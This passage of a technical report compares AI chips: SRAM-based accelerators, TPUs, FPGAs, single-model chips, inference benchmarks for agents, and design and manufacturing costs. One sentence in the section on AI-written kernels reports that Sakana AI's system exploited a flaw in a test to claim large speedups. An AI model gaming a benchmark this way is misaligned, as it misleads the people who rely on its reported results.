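| Google TPU v5e | HBM | 16 | 0.82 | 197 | 241 |
| Groq | SRAM | 0.23 | 80 | 188 | 2.4 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | SRAM | 44 | 21,000 | 125,000 | 6 |

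The peak speeds are not all at the same precision (1,979 is the H100's 8-bit rating, while 197 is the TPU v5e's 16-bit rating), so small differences in the last column mean little, but the gap between hundreds and single digits is real. When serving a single user, a Groq chip can use much of its arithmetic capacity, while an H100 would use 0.3%.

The drawback is that this approach takes more chips. Holding the 70-gigabyte model takes one H100, two Cerebras wafers or 305 Groq chips, not counting memory for caches. Each Groq chip has to pass its results to others, so chip-to-chip links matter most for Groq, whose design does the most to remove the memory bottleneck.

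These chips also make it harder to measure computing power by memory. Epoch AI estimates the HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips by multiplying each chip's sales by its bandwidth, so a Groq processor, which has no HBM, would count as zero. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* makes this point about SRAM designs in general. It gives Groq's bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, nearly twice the figure in the table, probably because it describes a newer chip. Any export rule that limits memory bandwidth also has to account for chips that use SRAM instead of HBM.

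### Eight platforms side by side

Golden and colleagues at Harvard and Meta published the broadest comparison of these designs in April 2026. It covers Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, the Cerebras CS-3, SambaNova's SN-40, Groq's processor, Intel's Gaudi and Google's TPU v5e. SambaNova's chip has blocks that its software can rearrange into a systolic array like the TPU's or into a more conventional parallel processor.

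The researchers wanted to test real machines instead of trusting specifications, but could do so only in part. They had one Cerebras wafer and one rack of 72 Groq chips. For some models they had to use the companies' online services (APIs), where a user can time the answers but can't see how many chips produced them or how much power the chips drew. The table shows how they ran the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the results. Latency per token is the time the smaller model took to write each token, for small batches of requests. Power is shown as a percentage of the maximum the manufacturer designed the system to draw.

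| Platform | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Latency per token, 8B (H100 = 100%) | Power during decode | Power when idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, H100 | hardware | hardware | 100% (H100) | 50–60% | 20% |
| AMD MI300X | hardware | hardware | – | 80% | 20% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | hardware | API | 23% | 100% | 80% |
| SambaNova SN-40 | API | API | 49% | 75% (older SN-30) | 40% (older SN-30) |
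| Groq | API | API | 30% | – | – |
| Intel Gaudi 1 | hardware | hardware | – | 45–60% | 30% |
| Google TPU v5e | hardware | hardware | – | not available | not available |

Cerebras was 4.4 times as fast as the H100, Groq 3.3 times and SambaNova twice. The Cerebras wafer has about 6,300 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so its lead in speed is far smaller than its lead in bandwidth. Once reading the weights takes almost no time, speed depends on other delays, which the roofline formula doesn't include.

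The paper attributes most of the gap to hardware. Turning off the H100's best software optimisations made it up to 2.14 times slower, while six months of updates to Groq's software made no measurable difference. But the Groq and SambaNova results came from online services running on an unknown number of chips, so they are better evidence of how fast the companies can serve a small model than of how good each chip is.

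For the 70-billion-parameter model, Golden and colleagues calculated performance from specifications because they didn't have enough hardware. Assuming a text of 128,000 tokens, they found that the platforms would need anywhere from 2 to 576 chips to hold the model, with the upper figure equal to eight full Groq racks. When they ignored the time chips spend communicating, no other platform was both faster and more energy-efficient than Groq for decode. This no longer held once they included communication time.

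Cerebras did best with small batches in the same model, but as batches grew, the H100, MI300X, TPU and SambaNova chips offered better combinations of speed and energy use. The size of the model also mattered, since with the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the H100 and MI300X were among the best choices even for a single request. A company that sells very fast answers to a few customers might therefore choose a different chip from one that serves millions of people as cheaply as possible.

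The power measurements give another reason to keep the specialised systems busy. The Cerebras system used 80% of its maximum power while idle. The paper estimates that it has to work about 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. The comparison probably favours the GPUs somewhat, because Nvidia's and AMD's figures come from sensors in the GPUs, whereas those for Cerebras and SambaNova come from the power supply to the rack, which would include fans, pumps and other equipment.

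Golden and colleagues report that Cerebras needs 34,454 times less energy per byte than the H100 to move data 161 millimetres, and 2.74 times less than Groq. Together, these figures would make Groq's links about 12,600 times as efficient as Nvidia's, which is hard to believe because both carry data from one chip to another. The paper also gives the formula as power divided by time, but energy is power multiplied by time. This may be only a misprint, but the ratios need checking before anyone relies on them. Keeping data on one piece of silicon surely saves energy, as Dally's figures in the previous section suggest, but not necessarily as much as the paper reports.

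Getting models to run at all was the biggest problem. Compiling a model for Groq could take 75 minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of chips. Compiling on the specialised platforms took up to 5,000 times as long as on GPUs. It took about a year and a half of work with Groq to get a Llama model running on nine racks, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would run. The batch size couldn't be changed freely on the Cerebras and Groq machines, so its effect had to be calculated.

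The study provides little evidence about current GPUs and TPUs. The newest Nvidia chip in the study is the H100, which came out in 2022. Google has released several TPU generations since the v5e, and Gaudi 1 is the first generation of its line. The study also has no power figures for the TPU, so it doesn't show whether Ironwood's likely advantage per watt carries over to inference.

### Separate chips for training and inference

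Chip designers can also give up on making one chip do everything. Google's eighth TPU generation consists of the TPU 8t, for training, and the TPU 8i, for inference. Google used to alternate between kinds of chip from one year to the next, and ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that it now makes two in a single year. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives these specifications (again, the last row is calculated):

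| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Edge of the roof (operations per byte) | 1,930 | 1,174 |

The 8i, the inference chip, has 20% less arithmetic speed than the 8t but a third more memory and bandwidth. Each user adds two operations per 4-bit weight, or four per byte. Ignoring caches, the 8t would need about 480 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 8i about 290. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says the company chose the amount of SRAM in the 8i to suit the caches of reasoning models. The 8i still relies on HBM, though, because its 384 megabytes of SRAM couldn't hold the weights of a large model.

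The links also differ. TPUs usually sit in a three-dimensional grid, with each chip connected directly to its neighbours. That suits training, but a message between distant chips must pass through many others. In models such as DeepSeek-V3, each token uses a few parts of the neural network, called experts, which may be on any chip. Google therefore connected up to 1,152 TPU 8i chips in a layout called Boardfly, made up of 36 closely linked groups. The longest route between two chips is seven steps, compared with 16 in a grid of similar size, according to the analyst firm NAND Research.

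The terms "training chip" and "inference chip" describe what each chip does best. Google markets the TPU 8i for reinforcement learning as well as inference, because a model has to generate many answers during that kind of training. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists another version, the 8tx, for confidential inference and small-scale training. A regulator who saw a building full of TPU 8i chips therefore couldn't conclude that nobody was training models there.

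Amazon's Trainium3SR system splits inference between two kinds of chip, with the ordinary Trainium3 handling prefill and a new SRAM chip handling decode. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, Amazon says its coding model Ergo writes up to 2,200 tokens per second on the combined system and just over 400 on Trainium3 alone. Amazon opened the system to a limited number of customers in December 2026, so outsiders have had little chance to check those speeds. GPU operators also separate the two phases, but they can do it with identical chips. The best GB200 and GB300 results that Quilici and colleagues found for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro came from running prefill and decode on different groups of GPUs.

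OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* explains that a company that knows its own models can get more work per watt by designing a chip around them. In August 2026, OpenAI published tests on three open models against Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt and answered 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast, according to Inc. Russia. Its rated power is 700 watts, compared with 1,200 to 1,400 for the Nvidia systems, so each chip appears to do roughly as much work as a Blackwell GPU at about half the power. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and OpenAI doesn't expect to deploy the chip widely until 2027, when it will compete with Nvidia's Rubin.

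### Measuring inference for AI agents

OpenAI used InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. Until recently, the benchmark tested single requests, for example with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An AI agent that writes software instead calls the model repeatedly as it reads files and runs programs, each time with a longer history.

Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 of their firm's sessions with the programming agent Claude Code and replayed them on different chips. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Nearly all the input was history the model had already processed. A chip that still holds the cached results of that processing can skip the work, but one that has run out of room must fetch them from slower memory or compute them again.

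Two of Nvidia's GPUs show how much memory capacity matters. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but a server of B300s had room to cache almost twice as many tokens (43 million, compared with 22 million) because the model's weights take up the same amount of space in both. The B300s had 91% of the history they needed in their own fast memory while serving 384 sessions at once, compared with 73% for the B200s while serving only 196. The older H200 gave competitive value for money with a few users but fell behind with many because it had too little memory.

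Software can matter more than memory or chip-to-chip links. AMD's MI355X has the same memory bandwidth as the B200 and 60% more capacity. But when Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs ran the model Qwen3.5 on the same open-source software, Nvidia's did more than 20 times as well at a speed of 90 tokens per second per user. With AMD's own software, the MI355X beat even the GB300 on performance per dollar in part of the Kimi K3 test. On the model MiniMax M3, ordinary servers of B200s and B300s gave better value than the 72-GPU racks, partly because the program that assigns requests to GPUs couldn't keep up. Google Cloud's guide *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* treats a result well below the roofline as a sign that the software needs more work.

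In August, these tests covered only Nvidia and AMD GPUs, with TPUs due later in the year. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index for a wider comparison. The index is calculated from each chip's specifications and estimates how many agent requests the chip can serve at once, assuming that each request has 262,000 tokens of history in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and the shortest number format the chip supports, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT.

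On this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s, though its peak 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times an H200's. The H200 can't do 4-bit arithmetic, while the GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 7.6 times the H200's peak 8-bit speed. The GB300 also has about twice as much memory, which can hold twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit ones.

The choice of measure also changes each chip's share of the world's computing power. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) made up about half of the total peak 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold, but 73% of their capacity to serve agents. Per unit of rated speed, Blackwell chips could therefore serve about 2.7 times as many agents as the other chips could on average. Google's Ironwood made up another 14% of agent capacity.

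In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with sales figures to get the growth estimates in the first section, which were 4.6-fold for agents and 2.6-fold for peak 8-bit speed. The estimates compare the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and Li put a 90% chance on the true figure for agents being between 4.2 and 5.1.

That range covers uncertainty about how many chips companies sold and of which kinds, but not errors in the index itself, which doesn't account for software. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would stay the same. If older chips came closer to their calculated values, the 4.6 figure would be too high. It could also be too low, since Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200,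 ran Kimi K3 poorly, partly because nobody had tuned the software for them.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow in any case. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on the same index.

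## Flexibility: FPGAs, software and the risk that algorithms change

An AI accelerator often takes one or two years to develop, while new language models appear every few months, as Zhang, He and colleagues point out in *FlexLLM* (2026). A chip that fits today's models too closely may be out of date before it goes on sale. FPGAs reduce this risk because their owners can change the circuit after manufacture. GPUs and most AI ASICs keep the same circuit and adapt through software. A few start-ups have accepted the risk and designed chips for one type of model, or for a single model.

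### How an FPGA works

An FPGA contains a large number of lookup tables, each of which stores the answers to a tiny logic problem. Suppose a designer wants to add two one-bit numbers, A and B. One table stores the last digit of the sum and another stores the digit to carry:

| A | B | Table 1 (last digit) | Table 2 (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

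If the designer changes the contents of Table 2 to 0, 1, 1, 1, it checks whether at least one input is 1 instead of computing a carry. Flip-flops beside the tables hold results until the next clock cycle. Wires and programmable switches join the tables into larger circuits. A file called a bitstream sets every table and switch, so loading a new bitstream gives the chip a new circuit.

A multiplier made of lookup tables takes up a lot of space, so FPGAs also contain ready-made multipliers and blocks of memory. The design in *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does two multiplications at once in one of these multipliers. Its weights have only 4 bits, so two of them fit side by side. The same method works in decimals, where multiplying 3,004 by 7 gives 21,028, which contains both 3 × 7 (21) and 4 × 7 (28). Xilinx, now part of AMD, designed the multiplier years before this 4-bit format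 existed.

### What rewiring costs

*Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compared the same set of circuits built on an FPGA and as ASICs, using comparable 90-nanometre manufacturing processes. The table shows how much worse the FPGA did on average. Dynamic power is the power a circuit uses when its signals change.

| What the circuit used on the FPGA | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
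|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35 times | 3.4 times | 14 times |
| Also ready-made multipliers | 25 times | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| Also memory blocks | 33 times | 3.5 times | 14 times |
| Both multipliers and memory blocks | 18 times | 3.0 times | 7.1 times |

Most of the extra area goes to the wiring and switches. In a model of another FPGA, Kuon and Rose found that lookup tables and flip-flops took up 3.4% of the area. If an ASIC needed that much area for the same logic, the FPGA would be about 29 times as large (100 ÷ 3.4), close to the 35 times they measured.

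Ready-made blocks narrow the gap in area because they are nearly the same as the circuits in an ASIC. Kuon and Rose estimate that a design that used every block on the chip would need only 4.7 times the area of an ASIC, though they didn't measure this. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplication, so they probably do better than the average circuit in the study. The blocks hardly improved speed, partly because signals need extra wiring to reach them.

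The manufacturing process is now very old, and some of the study's choices favour the FPGA. Kuon and Rose counted only the parts of the chip each circuit used, although a buyer pays for all of it. They also used the fastest grade of FPGA. With the slowest grade, the delay for circuits made only of lookup tables was 4.6 times that of the ASIC.

An FPGA can be much less efficient than an ASIC and still use less energy than a GPU. A GPU uses energy to fetch instructions and manage threads, as Dally's figures showed, while an FPGA can have the steps of the calculation built into its circuit.

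### From Bing to language models

Microsoft was the best-known company to use FPGAs for neural networks on a large scale. Its Project Brainwave ran neural networks for Bing search and the Azure cloud service on Intel's Stratix 10 FPGAs, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Brainwave divided a network among several FPGAs to get answers quickly. That suited a search engine, which can't keep people waiting while it collects a large batch of requests.

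Brainwave also influenced later GPUs. It used a number format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent, and Yang and colleagues trace the current Microscaling formats back to that format. In the 4-bit version, MXFP4, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.25 bits on average. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have circuits for MXFP4.

Researchers have since run small language models on FPGAs. The table summarises four comparisons with GPUs, including two by groups not yet mentioned, in *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and *SymbolicLight V2* (2026). All the FPGA results come from serving one user at a time.

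| Study | FPGA and GPU | Model | Speed | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | AMD V80, Nvidia A100 | Qwen 3 1.7B | FPGA 1.1–1.5 times as fast | GPU used 3.1–5.9 times as much |
| Zhang and colleagues | AMD U280, Nvidia A100 | Llama 3.2 1B | FPGA 1.3 times as fast | GPU used 3.1 times as much |
| Yang and colleagues | AMD U55C, Nvidia A40 | Models of 1 to 20 billion parameters | GPU 2.7 times as fast | GPU used 1.75 times as much |
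| *SymbolicLight V2* | FPGA, Nvidia RTX 5090 | A partly brain-inspired model | FPGA 1.6 times as fast | GPU used 9 times as much |

Although the last result is the most impressive, it is the least useful for comparing chips. The FPGA used whole numbers while the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers, the power sensors weren't calibrated against each other, and the GPU ran in its fastest recorded configuration rather than its most energy-efficient one.

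Zhang and colleagues also ran the two chips with different number formats. Their A100 can read memory 4.2 times as fast as the FPGA, but it had to read 16-bit weights while the FPGA read 4-bit ones. These differences nearly cancel out, so the FPGA's lead is weak evidence of how it would compare with a GPU that also uses 4-bit weights.

He and colleagues tested that case. Their FPGA was 1.46 times as fast as an A100 with 16-bit weights, 1.21 times as fast with 8-bit weights, and only 1.10 times as fast in decode with 4-bit weights. They calculated that the A100 with 4-bit weights would be faster for a model with 32 billion parameters.

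To get even this far, the designers had to avoid most of the multiplication, the operation FPGAs are worst at. Suppose two weights are 1 and 3. The designers store the answers for some typical pairs of inputs, such as (6, 2) and (4, 5), in advance: 6×1 + 2×3 = 12 and 4×1 + 5×3 = 19. When the input (6, 3) arrives, the circuit finds the nearest stored pair, (6, 2), and fetches 12. The exact answer is 15, so the designers have to train the network to tolerate such errors. The network's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 33.1% to 30.8%.

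Yang and colleagues' comparison is the fairest on number format, because their FPGA and GPU both read MXFP4 weights. Most of them work for HyperAccel, a South Korean company that designs AI accelerators, yet they report that the GPU was faster. The FPGA used less energy because it drew less power, but this advantage shrank with longer texts. At 16,000 tokens, the GPU used only 1.18 times as much energy as the FPGA and was 4.2 times as fast, mainly because the FPGA design read parts of the KV cache repeatedly.

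It isn't clear whether long texts are a problem for FPGAs in general. He and colleagues found that the FPGAs' energy advantage grew as the model wrote longer answers. The survey *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) describes a similar conflict in earlier work, which it couldn't resolve because one of the studies hadn't reported how speed changed with text length.

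### Why data centres rarely use FPGAs

The roofline model from the previous section gives the number of users an FPGA can serve at once before arithmetic limits its total output. At the clock speed He and colleagues achieved, the V80 can do 25 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 819 gigabytes per second, or about 31 operations per byte, compared with 312 for the A100. With ordinary multiplication and 8-bit weights, each user adds two operations per byte, so the V80 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 15 users and the A100 at about 156. Between 15 and 156 users, adding more users increases the total number of tokens the A100 produces per second, but not the V80's total.

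FPGAs are at an even greater disadvantage in training, because it processes many tokens together. A GB300's 8-bit rating is 200 times that of this V80 design. An FPGA's advantages with a single user therefore matter little to a company that wants to train a large model or serve millions of people.

GPUs have also improved through software. On one A100, better attention code and weights stored in fewer bits made Llama 2 7B run 2.4 times as fast and 3.3 times as energy-efficiently, according to He and colleagues. The GPU was then 2 to 6.4 times as fast as the best earlier FPGA designs.

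Rewiring an FPGA also takes skilled work. A design written at the level of individual circuits can take more than 100,000 lines of code, according to Zhang and colleagues. With their library of ready-made parts, they built a complete system in less than two months with only about 1,000 new lines. The library makes FPGAs more practical, but two months is still a long time to support one small model.

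A new circuit doesn't always fit, either. When Yang and colleagues added MXFP4 to their FPGA, the software couldn't wire the new arithmetic units beside the existing unit for other operations, so they had to halve that unit. The new circuit was usually faster, but it was 9% slower than the old one when running Llama 3.2 1B on a text of 16,000 tokens.

FPGAs remain useful where there is one user and little power is available, as in a robot or a smart-home device. They can also work alongside a GPU. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) used an FPGA to search a model's memory and retrieve documents, tasks that involve a lot of reading and little arithmetic, and left the large multiplications to the GPU. For retrieving documents, the GPU alone used 1.07 to 1.21 times as much energy as the combined system. In one test of a model with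 long-term memory, the GPU alone used 4.66 times as much.

### Flexibility through software

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, released in 2007. It includes an extended version of the C++ programming language, a compiler, tools for finding errors and slow steps, and libraries of prewritten code. Much of that code is kernels, programs that run one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Most AI developers never write a kernel. They use a framework such as PyTorch, where they can write a matrix multiplication in one line of Python and the framework selects a suitable kernel.

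Other chipmakers support the same frameworks where they can and supply their own software underneath.

| Chip | Main software | Tool for writing custom kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | CUDA, usually through PyTorch | CUDA C++ or Triton |
| Google TPU | The XLA compiler, usually through Google's JAX framework | Pallas |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron, with PyTorch or JAX | Neuron Kernel Interface |
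| Huawei Ascend | CANN, with PyTorch or Huawei's MindSpore | Ascend C |

A model's weights are easy to move to another kind of chip because they are just numbers, but the program that uses them is harder to move. Engineers have to replace any operation the new chip doesn't support and rewrite the custom kernels that made the model fast on the old one. They may need to change the number format. They also have to divide the model among the chips again, since the new ones will have different memory and links. Then they must check that the answers are still right. Small differences in rounding are normal, but they can hide a real mistake.

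Golden and colleagues count more than 3,000 supported operations in PyTorch but only a few hundred in the software for SambaNova and Groq. In small tests, Groq's chip multiplied matrices 14 times as fast as an H100, but its software lacked PyTorch's standard attention operation, so a model had to carry out attention in several separate steps. Cerebras requires developers to use a special version of PyTorch and set up their tables of numbers in advance. Developers also face the long compilation times described earlier. Chinese developers have had comparable trouble with Ascend.

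Golden and colleagues rate the software for TPUs and Intel's Gaudi as the most advanced outside GPUs. Google has run its own models on TPUs for years, so it has already done much of the software work. A company with years of CUDA code would have to pay to move that code to TPUs, which would need to be clearly cheaper or faster to justify the expense.

### Whether AI can write the missing software

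Language models are good at programming, so they might make it much cheaper to support a new chip. Golden and colleagues suggest that the models could write kernels in a fraction of the time human engineers need, but present this as a direction for future work, not a result.

Earlier tests are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, Stanford's KernelBench tested language models on 250 tasks for Nvidia GPUs, and the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of them. The Japanese company Sakana AI claimed kernels written by its system ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, then admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the test. Later that year, Google said its AlphaEvolve system had made one of Gemini's training kernels 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

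Models have become far better at programming since then, so the KernelBench score is a poor guide to what they can do now. Google's result is more relevant because it concerns TPUs, but AlphaEvolve was improving a kernel that already worked, with Google's own engineers and chips available to check it. Porting a whole model to an unfamiliar chip would be harder. There is much less public code for Trainium or Ascend than for CUDA, and a model can't learn about limitations that the chipmaker hasn't documented. Kernels are easier to check than most software, though, because a program can time them and compare their answers with a slower version's.

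### The hardware lottery

So far, chips have had to adapt as algorithms changed. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that hardware also influences algorithms, because a research idea can win by suiting the available hardware and software even if another idea is better.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the essential ideas by the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them poorly. The field took off only after researchers found that GPUs, developed for video games, were good at the arithmetic. In Hwang's account, the turning point came in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, achieved an error rate below 25% in a well-known image-recognition contest. Every entry in 2010 and 2011 had been above that.

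Hooker worried that specialised chips would make it harder for new methods to succeed. If researchers have to test an unusual method on a chip built for matrix multiplication, the method will look slow and they may drop it. One of her examples was capsule networks, which were meant to recognise objects from different angles but used operations that ran badly on GPUs and TPUs. Her argument is hard to test, because capsule networks may have failed because they weren't very good, and nobody knows how good the abandoned methods would have become on suitable hardware.

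Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, seem at first to be evidence against her, because the design, which goes back to 1991, has become standard in large models even though it is awkward for chips that work best on large, regular multiplications. The difficulty is that different tokens need different experts, which splits each batch into small groups. Most of DeepSeek-V3's layers have 256 experts each, and the model picks 8 of them for each token, so a batch of 320 tokens gives each expert only 10 on average.

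But the irregularity that succeeded is a kind that chips can handle. Each expert is an ordinary table of weights, so once the tokens reach it, the chip does normal matrix multiplication. Skipping individual weights scattered through the network could in principle save just as much arithmetic, but it has been much less successful because chips can't easily take advantage of the gaps. Nvidia's sparsity feature requires a fixed pattern of zeros that most models lack. Hardware seems to have shaped the method without preventing its adoption, and chipmakers have since changed their designs to suit it, as Google did with the TPU 8i's links.

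The move to shorter numbers also shows influence in both directions. Nvidia's A100 worked with 16-bit floating-point numbers in 2020, and its successor, the H100, added 8-bit ones in 2022. Developers now release models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Kimi K3, with weights in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. Each step favored models that could tolerate less precision. But Microsoft ran an earlier version of the idea behind MXFP4 on its FPGAs before Nvidia built it into a GPU, so work on flexible chips helped change the design of more rigid ones.

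The models also limit how far chips can specialize in low-precision arithmetic. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on finding and using information in texts of 32,000 tokens. It scored 90.6% with 16-bit numbers in attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, and 19.8% with 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit attention, their FPGA's arithmetic circuits spent 56–77% of their time on 16-bit work, even though most of the weights had 4 bits. A chip that could do only 4-bit arithmetic would be unsuitable for such a model.

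A new number format usually makes an older chip less efficient but not obsolete. The A40 in the same study dates from 2020, three years before the industry standardised MXFP4. It has no circuits for the format, so a software kernel converts the weights to 16 bits as they arrive. Thanks to that software and its fast fixed circuits, the A40 still generated tokens 2.7 times as fast as the FPGA, a reconfigurable chip with a new circuit designed for MXFP4 weights.

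### Chips for one architecture or one model

Hwang noticed in 2018 that chips were becoming more specialized while researchers were trying to build more general systems. Two start-ups have since taken chip specialization much further than Google did with the TPU.

Etched, an American company, announced a chip called Sohu in June 2024. It runs only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Leaving out the circuits that other networks need makes room for more multipliers. Etched claimed that an eight-chip server would generate more than 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B across all users.

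That was the company's own figure, from before customers had the chip. Processing one token takes about two operations for each of the model's 70 billion parameters, or 140 billion operations. At 62,500 tokens per second, each chip would have to do at least 8,750 trillion useful operations per second. A GB300, which came out later, is rated at 5,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, and usually achieves much less. Etched's claim isn't physically absurd, but it needs an independent test with a stated number format and text length.

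Sohu's design depends on transformers remaining dominant, as they have been since the late 2010s. It can't run the older networks used for image recognition, and a successful new type of language model could make it worthless. Changes within the transformer also matter. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, are transformers but need much more communication between chips than Llama 70B does.

Taalas, a Canadian company, went further and built the weights of one model into the chip. Hwang worried about this design because any flaw in the model stays in the chip. In February 2026, Taalas presented a chip containing Llama 3.1 8B and said it generated about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. An H100 with 8-bit weights has to read 8 gigabytes for each token, so it can't exceed about 420 tokens per second for one user. The Taalas chip avoids this limit because the weights are next to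 the circuits that use them.

Taalas put the model online, so outsiders could see that it was extremely fast. They couldn't measure how much power the chip used, as with the online services in Golden and colleagues' study, and the claims about power and cost come only from Taalas. The company acknowledged that shortening some weights to 3 bits made the answers worse. Buyers can adjust the model by adding a small set of extra weights, but they can't replace it.

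Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a new model into a chip, because it changes only a few of the chip's layers. Its first chip, which runs Llama 3.1, took much longer to appear after Meta released that model in July 2024. The chip holds only 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. For now, a fixed chip makes most sense for a small model that constantly does the same simple job, where speed and cost matter more than having the latest version.

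## What each kind of chip costs to design, buy and run

A company can buy finished GPUs or FPGAs, or it can pay to develop its own chip. Which is cheaper depends on four costs. The design costs the same whether the factory makes one chip or a million, while manufacturing adds a cost for every chip. The seller adds a margin to cover its design work, software and profit. The owner then pays for electricity, cooling, networking, buildings and staff over the several years the chip runs.

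### When a custom chip pays for itself

A custom chip pays off if the buyer needs more than the break-even number:

```
break-even number = design cost ÷ saving per unit of equal performance
```

As an example with invented prices, suppose a company spends $500 million designing a purpose-built chip. Each finished chip costs $20,000 and replaces a $30,000 GPU, saving $10,000. The company breaks even at 500,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50,000 chips.

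This assumes the two chips do the same amount of useful work. If the custom chip achieves only 70% of the GPU's useful speed, the company needs 1.43 of them to replace each GPU, at a cost of $28,571. The saving shrinks to $1,429 per GPU replaced, so the company has to replace 350,000 GPUs with 500,000 custom chips to break even, ten times as many custom chips as it would need at equal speed. At two-thirds of the GPU's speed, there is no saving.

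| Case | Cost of GPU | Cost of custom chips that do the same work | Saving | Custom chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50,000 |
| 70% of the GPU's speed | $30,000 | $28,571 | $1,429 | 500,000 |
| 70% of the speed, but both chips cost $15,000 less | $15,000 | $7,143 | $7,857 | 91,000 |
| Equal speed, one year late | $22,736 | $20,000 | $2,736 | 183,000 |

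The third row shows that low speed matters less when the custom chip costs only a third as much as the GPU. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, if the custom chip arrives a year late, the same GPU performance costs about a quarter less by then.

Only a few companies need chips in these quantities. At the rate Broadcom shipped TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, Google's programme would pass 50,000 chips in six days and 500,000 in about eight weeks. Amazon had received more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by February 2026, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's chip sales data. But a company's size doesn't guarantee that its chip programme will succeed. In *TPUv7*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) describe Microsoft's custom chip programme as struggling.

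A company that needs 1,000 custom chips would pay $500,000 per chip in design costs. Buying FPGAs avoids that cost, because the manufacturer has already designed the chip and spreads the expense over all its customers. An FPGA needs far more silicon than a custom chip for the same circuit, as Kuon and Rose measured, so the same performance costs more. But if matching each custom chip cost an extra $10,000, FPGAs would still be cheaper for any order below 50,000. The buyer also has to pay engineers to program the FPGAs, and ordinary GPUs may do the job for less, which limits FPGAs to small orders with unusual requirements.

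### What a chip costs to make

The estimates in the next table come from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, except the last row, which is the remainder.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory | $1,100 | 17% |
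| Processors and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies, the silicon that does the arithmetic | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

The third row is large because a failed package ruins everything inside it. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. At 80%, Nvidia must package $4,750 worth of logic dies and memory for every $3,800 worth it can sell.

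GPUs and TPUs differ mainly in their logic dies, which make up only 14% of the B200's cost. Halving the cost of the dies would save $450 per chip directly, plus a little on failed packages. Both kinds of chip need the same expensive memory. Across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

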